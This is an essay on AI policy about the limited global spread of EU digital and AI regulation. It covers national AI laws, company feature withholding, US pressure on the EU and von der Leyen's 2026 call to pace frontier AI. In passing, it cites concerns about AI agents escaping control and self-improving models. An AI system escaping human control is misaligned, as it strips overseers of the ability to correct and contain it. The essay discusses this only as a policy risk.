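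Even the GDPR, usually cited as a success, has spread unevenly. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) examined 525 widely visited websites from several countries. About 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while many others showed them mainly in the EU. Sites connected to about half as many trackers when visited from Germany and Spain as when visited from outside the EU. The study calls this a "Brussels shield" because the law protects Europeans but does little for people elsewhere. Chatbots can detect a user's country as easily as websites can, so AI companies could also limit protections to Europe.

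### Features that companies withhold from Europe

Apple had not turned on Siri AI, its new assistant, in the EU by June 2026. Virkkunen told Axios that this was "their own decision" and that nothing in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) prevented a launch. The DMA is an EU competition law that requires the largest technology companies, or "gatekeepers", to open parts of their products to rivals.

Apple has blamed the DMA for earlier delays. In 2024 it held back Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, and said that the law's requirement that its products work with rivals' products could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones the following spring. In September 2025 the company called for the law's repeal.

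Apple and Virkkunen can both be telling the truth. The DMA doesn't ban a better Siri, but it may require Apple to give competing assistants similar access to the phone, and Apple may prefer not to launch on those terms. Its security argument has some merit, since an assistant with deep access to a phone could expose a lot of private information. But restricting that access also protects Apple from competition, so regulators have reason to doubt the argument.

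Meta went further in 2024, when it withheld versions of its Llama AI model that could process images from release to people and companies based in the EU. It cited an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main complaint then was about privacy law and training data.

Neither dispute was mainly about the AI Act, so they don't show how companies will treat its frontier rules. But they do show an option that the simplest version of Bradford's theory leaves out. Apple could keep selling iPhones in Europe without one feature, instead of obeying Europe's rules worldwide or leaving, and customers elsewhere noticed no difference. Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 prediction that companies wouldn't apply much of the DMA or the DSA worldwide has held up well. They reasoned that companies could separate their markets cheaply and that the forbidden practices were valuable.

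### What six countries enacted, dropped or debated

Shared wording, or a statement by the drafters, is better evidence of copying than similar rules are.

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. The law singles out "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical care, requires notices when people are dealing with AI, and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. These provisions resemble the EU's AI Act. But the Korean law doesn't ban any uses, and its highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

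Korean officials seem to have taken the general structure of their AI rules from Europe, but the threshold for extra safety duties from the United States. That threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure used in President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53.

Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. Earlier drafts had four levels of risk, like the EU's Act. The final law has three, with a separate list of prohibited conduct. It requires some high-risk systems to undergo a "conformity assessment", the European term for checking a product against legal requirements before sale. The law also includes a good deal of industrial policy, such as support for computing infrastructure.

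Brazil's bill is probably the closest of the six to the European model. A commission of legal experts prepared the original text after studying foreign laws, including the draft AI Act, and the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. It would ban some uses as excessively risky, regulate high-risk ones and adopt the AI Act's idea that general-purpose models can pose systemic risk. It would also require AI companies to pay for copyrighted training material, which the AI Act doesn't. But the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025, so it had not become law. In June 2026, Virkkunen was about to sign a separate agreement with Brazil on connectivity and data, according to Axios.

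Canada tried to follow the European model with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the government said it wanted the law to fit with the EU's. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. The next government's AI minister put more emphasis on growth and less on regulation.

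Japan chose a lighter approach. Its 2025 AI law lets officials investigate problems and advise companies, but it has no fines. Japan and Europe have also influenced each other. In 2023, before the EU had finished its own law, Japan led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code for advanced AI developers, covering testing, security and incident reports.

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators to oversee AI since 2023. Keir Starmer's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Britain is ahead of the EU on testing, because it already has a government institute that tests frontier models and the EU is still planning one.

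The forecast that governments would copy parts of the Act was right, but they have copied only parts, and fewer similar laws have followed than European officials hoped. In August, Bradford (2025) listed Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as countries working on AI laws. Canada's bill had already lapsed by then, and Australia and India decided before the end of the year to rely mainly on existing law.

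Efforts to copy the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) have also had limited success. CEPA reports that Japan's version covers only Apple and Google and a few issues, and that British regulators accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies. South Korea's government has refused to advance its own bill because it fears damaging trade with the United States.

A country can also copy a law without getting much protection from it. A $20,000 fine in Korea, for example, is unlikely to deter a large AI company. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 product liability directive, although it led to little litigation even in Europe. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects similar concerns about developing countries, which may lack the staff to enforce a European-style law or may need different rules suited to their economies.

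Siegmann and Anderljung thought the federal government was unlikely to copy the Act but expected some European ideas to reach American states, especially California. This partly happened in Virginia and Colorado, although neither state's European-style rules took effect. The surviving state laws on frontier models look more like a response to the same technology than an imitation of Europe.

### Deregulation at home and pressure from Washington

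Some observers think the EU is damaging its own influence. Sinha (2026) argues in *The Spillover Effects of EU’s Digital Deregulation Agenda* that the EU is giving up its most distinctive asset, other people's trust in its regulation, by weakening its digital rules. Before the omnibus, Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU could lose credibility and the power to set the agenda in international talks by deregulating.

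Europe's decision to postpone its rules for AI in hiring has probably made its model less credible abroad. A Brazilian senator who wants similar rules now has to explain why Europe delayed its own. But a legislature can still copy the text of the European law, and it may even benefit from waiting for the missing technical standards.

The American government has also pushed for weaker rules. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick linked any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the DMA and DSA, according to ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this "blackmail". The following month, the United States refused visas to Thierry Breton and other Europeans involved in countering online hate speech and disinformation, as Grobe reports. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the DMA for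 "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*.

It is hard to tell how much this pressure achieved. The Americans complained most loudly about the DMA and DSA, but the omnibus package did not change either law. Virkkunen opened three DMA investigations into cloud services the day before the Commission published the package, according to CEPA. The EU did delay the AI Act, but it had its own reasons for doing so.

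Companies and some member states also wanted the delay. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, cites an estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier. It names Poland and Denmark among the governments that favour deregulation. Washington's threats reinforced a change that many Europeans already supported.

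Dependence on American technology may be a more lasting problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has about 2%, according to Csernatoni. A government whose companies could lose access to the AI models they use has to think carefully before fining the developers. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, argued at a June 2026 conference co-hosted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center that threatening to exploit this dependence is self-defeating, because it drives Europeans to find other suppliers. The Commission's plans for computing power and alternative suppliers are consistent with his argument but will take years.

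The EU is still writing new rules. In September 2026 it announced an EU Kids Act that would keep children under 13 off social media and restrict their use of other services, including AI companions. Scott calls the combination of deregulation and new legislation a "Jekyll and Hyde moment". The EU is partly following others in restricting children's access. Australia had already barred under-16s from social media, and France and Denmark were working on their own limits before the Commission acted.

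### Von der Leyen's call to pace frontier AI

In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, two weeks after Chapel Hill, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier". She warned about hacking, escaped AI agents and models that improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*). She planned to bring the main American labs together and to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model testing and early warning.

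The European Commission's own summary of the initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), is more modest. In it, the Commission promises a discussion of how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts" to pace frontier AI development. That would mean supporting what companies had already chosen to do rather than imposing a limit on them.

The slogan was also American, so any influence may have run from San Francisco to Brussels. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she disliked hearing the rhetoric of Anthropic's Dario Amodei "copied almost wholesale".

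Critics doubted that the EU had much leverage. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a mixed response in the European Parliament, where sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere. The Commission can fine a company or take its model off the European market, but it can't stop the company from training a model in the United States. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface thought the invitation to the labs showed Europe's ambition to help govern frontier AI, but warned that Europe needs enough technical expertise of its own.

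Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed how direct the speech was. He wanted to know what Europe would do if a company couldn't show that a system would remain under meaningful human control. Von der Leyen had not answered publicly. Her strongest option would be to threaten to close the European market, but that would work only if the labs believed she would accept the cost to European businesses.

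The EU tech chief still has some leverage. Most of the leading American labs have signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office can demand their documents. A lab that wants to slow down might welcome a European rule, because its competitors would have to follow it too.

### How wide the Atlantic gap is

Several people who study both systems think the differences are smaller than politicians suggest. At the GW Regulatory Studies Center's conference, Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher at George Washington University, argued that Europe and the United States both started out wanting AI systems to be trustworthy and safe, and wanting to keep up with rivals. He sees a lot in common between the AI Act and the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, although the Act is law and American companies follow the NIST framework voluntarily.

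Jungherr's institute surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in policing and the military. Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers: they accepted most uses but were wary of weapons that kill without human control. This is evidence against the idea that Europeans regulate because they are unusually afraid of technology. It is weaker evidence about support for the AI Act, which doesn't cover military AI and mostly deals with more ordinary uses.

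The German Marshall Fund found that American state lawmakers who visited Paris and Brussels came away less convinced that Europe only wants to regulate. Many of the EU officials they met supported simpler rules. Its report names children's safety and "redlines" as promising subjects for cooperation. Redlines are uses of AI that both sides would forbid, such as social scoring or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

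None of these findings requires a Brussels effect. Dunne thinks the AI Act is unlikely to become the global default its drafters hoped for, and Jungherr joked that the idea was "Brussels fan fiction". He regards the GDPR's compliance costs as a warning to other countries. That seems too harsh on the GDPR, since companies and governments outside Europe did adopt parts of it. But on AI, the two men's views are compatible. The United States can move closer to Europe while European influence declines, because Americans have their own reasons to worry about chatbots and escaped models.

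Similar policies haven't produced much trust between the EU and the United States. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech*, writes that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI and children's safety, and that the Meta settlement mirrors the European Commission's findings against social media companies. But he thinks President Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 did more than any technology dispute to turn European officials against relying on the United States. The two sides still need an agreement on how police can get electronic evidence held across the Atlantic, but even that is politically out of reach for now.
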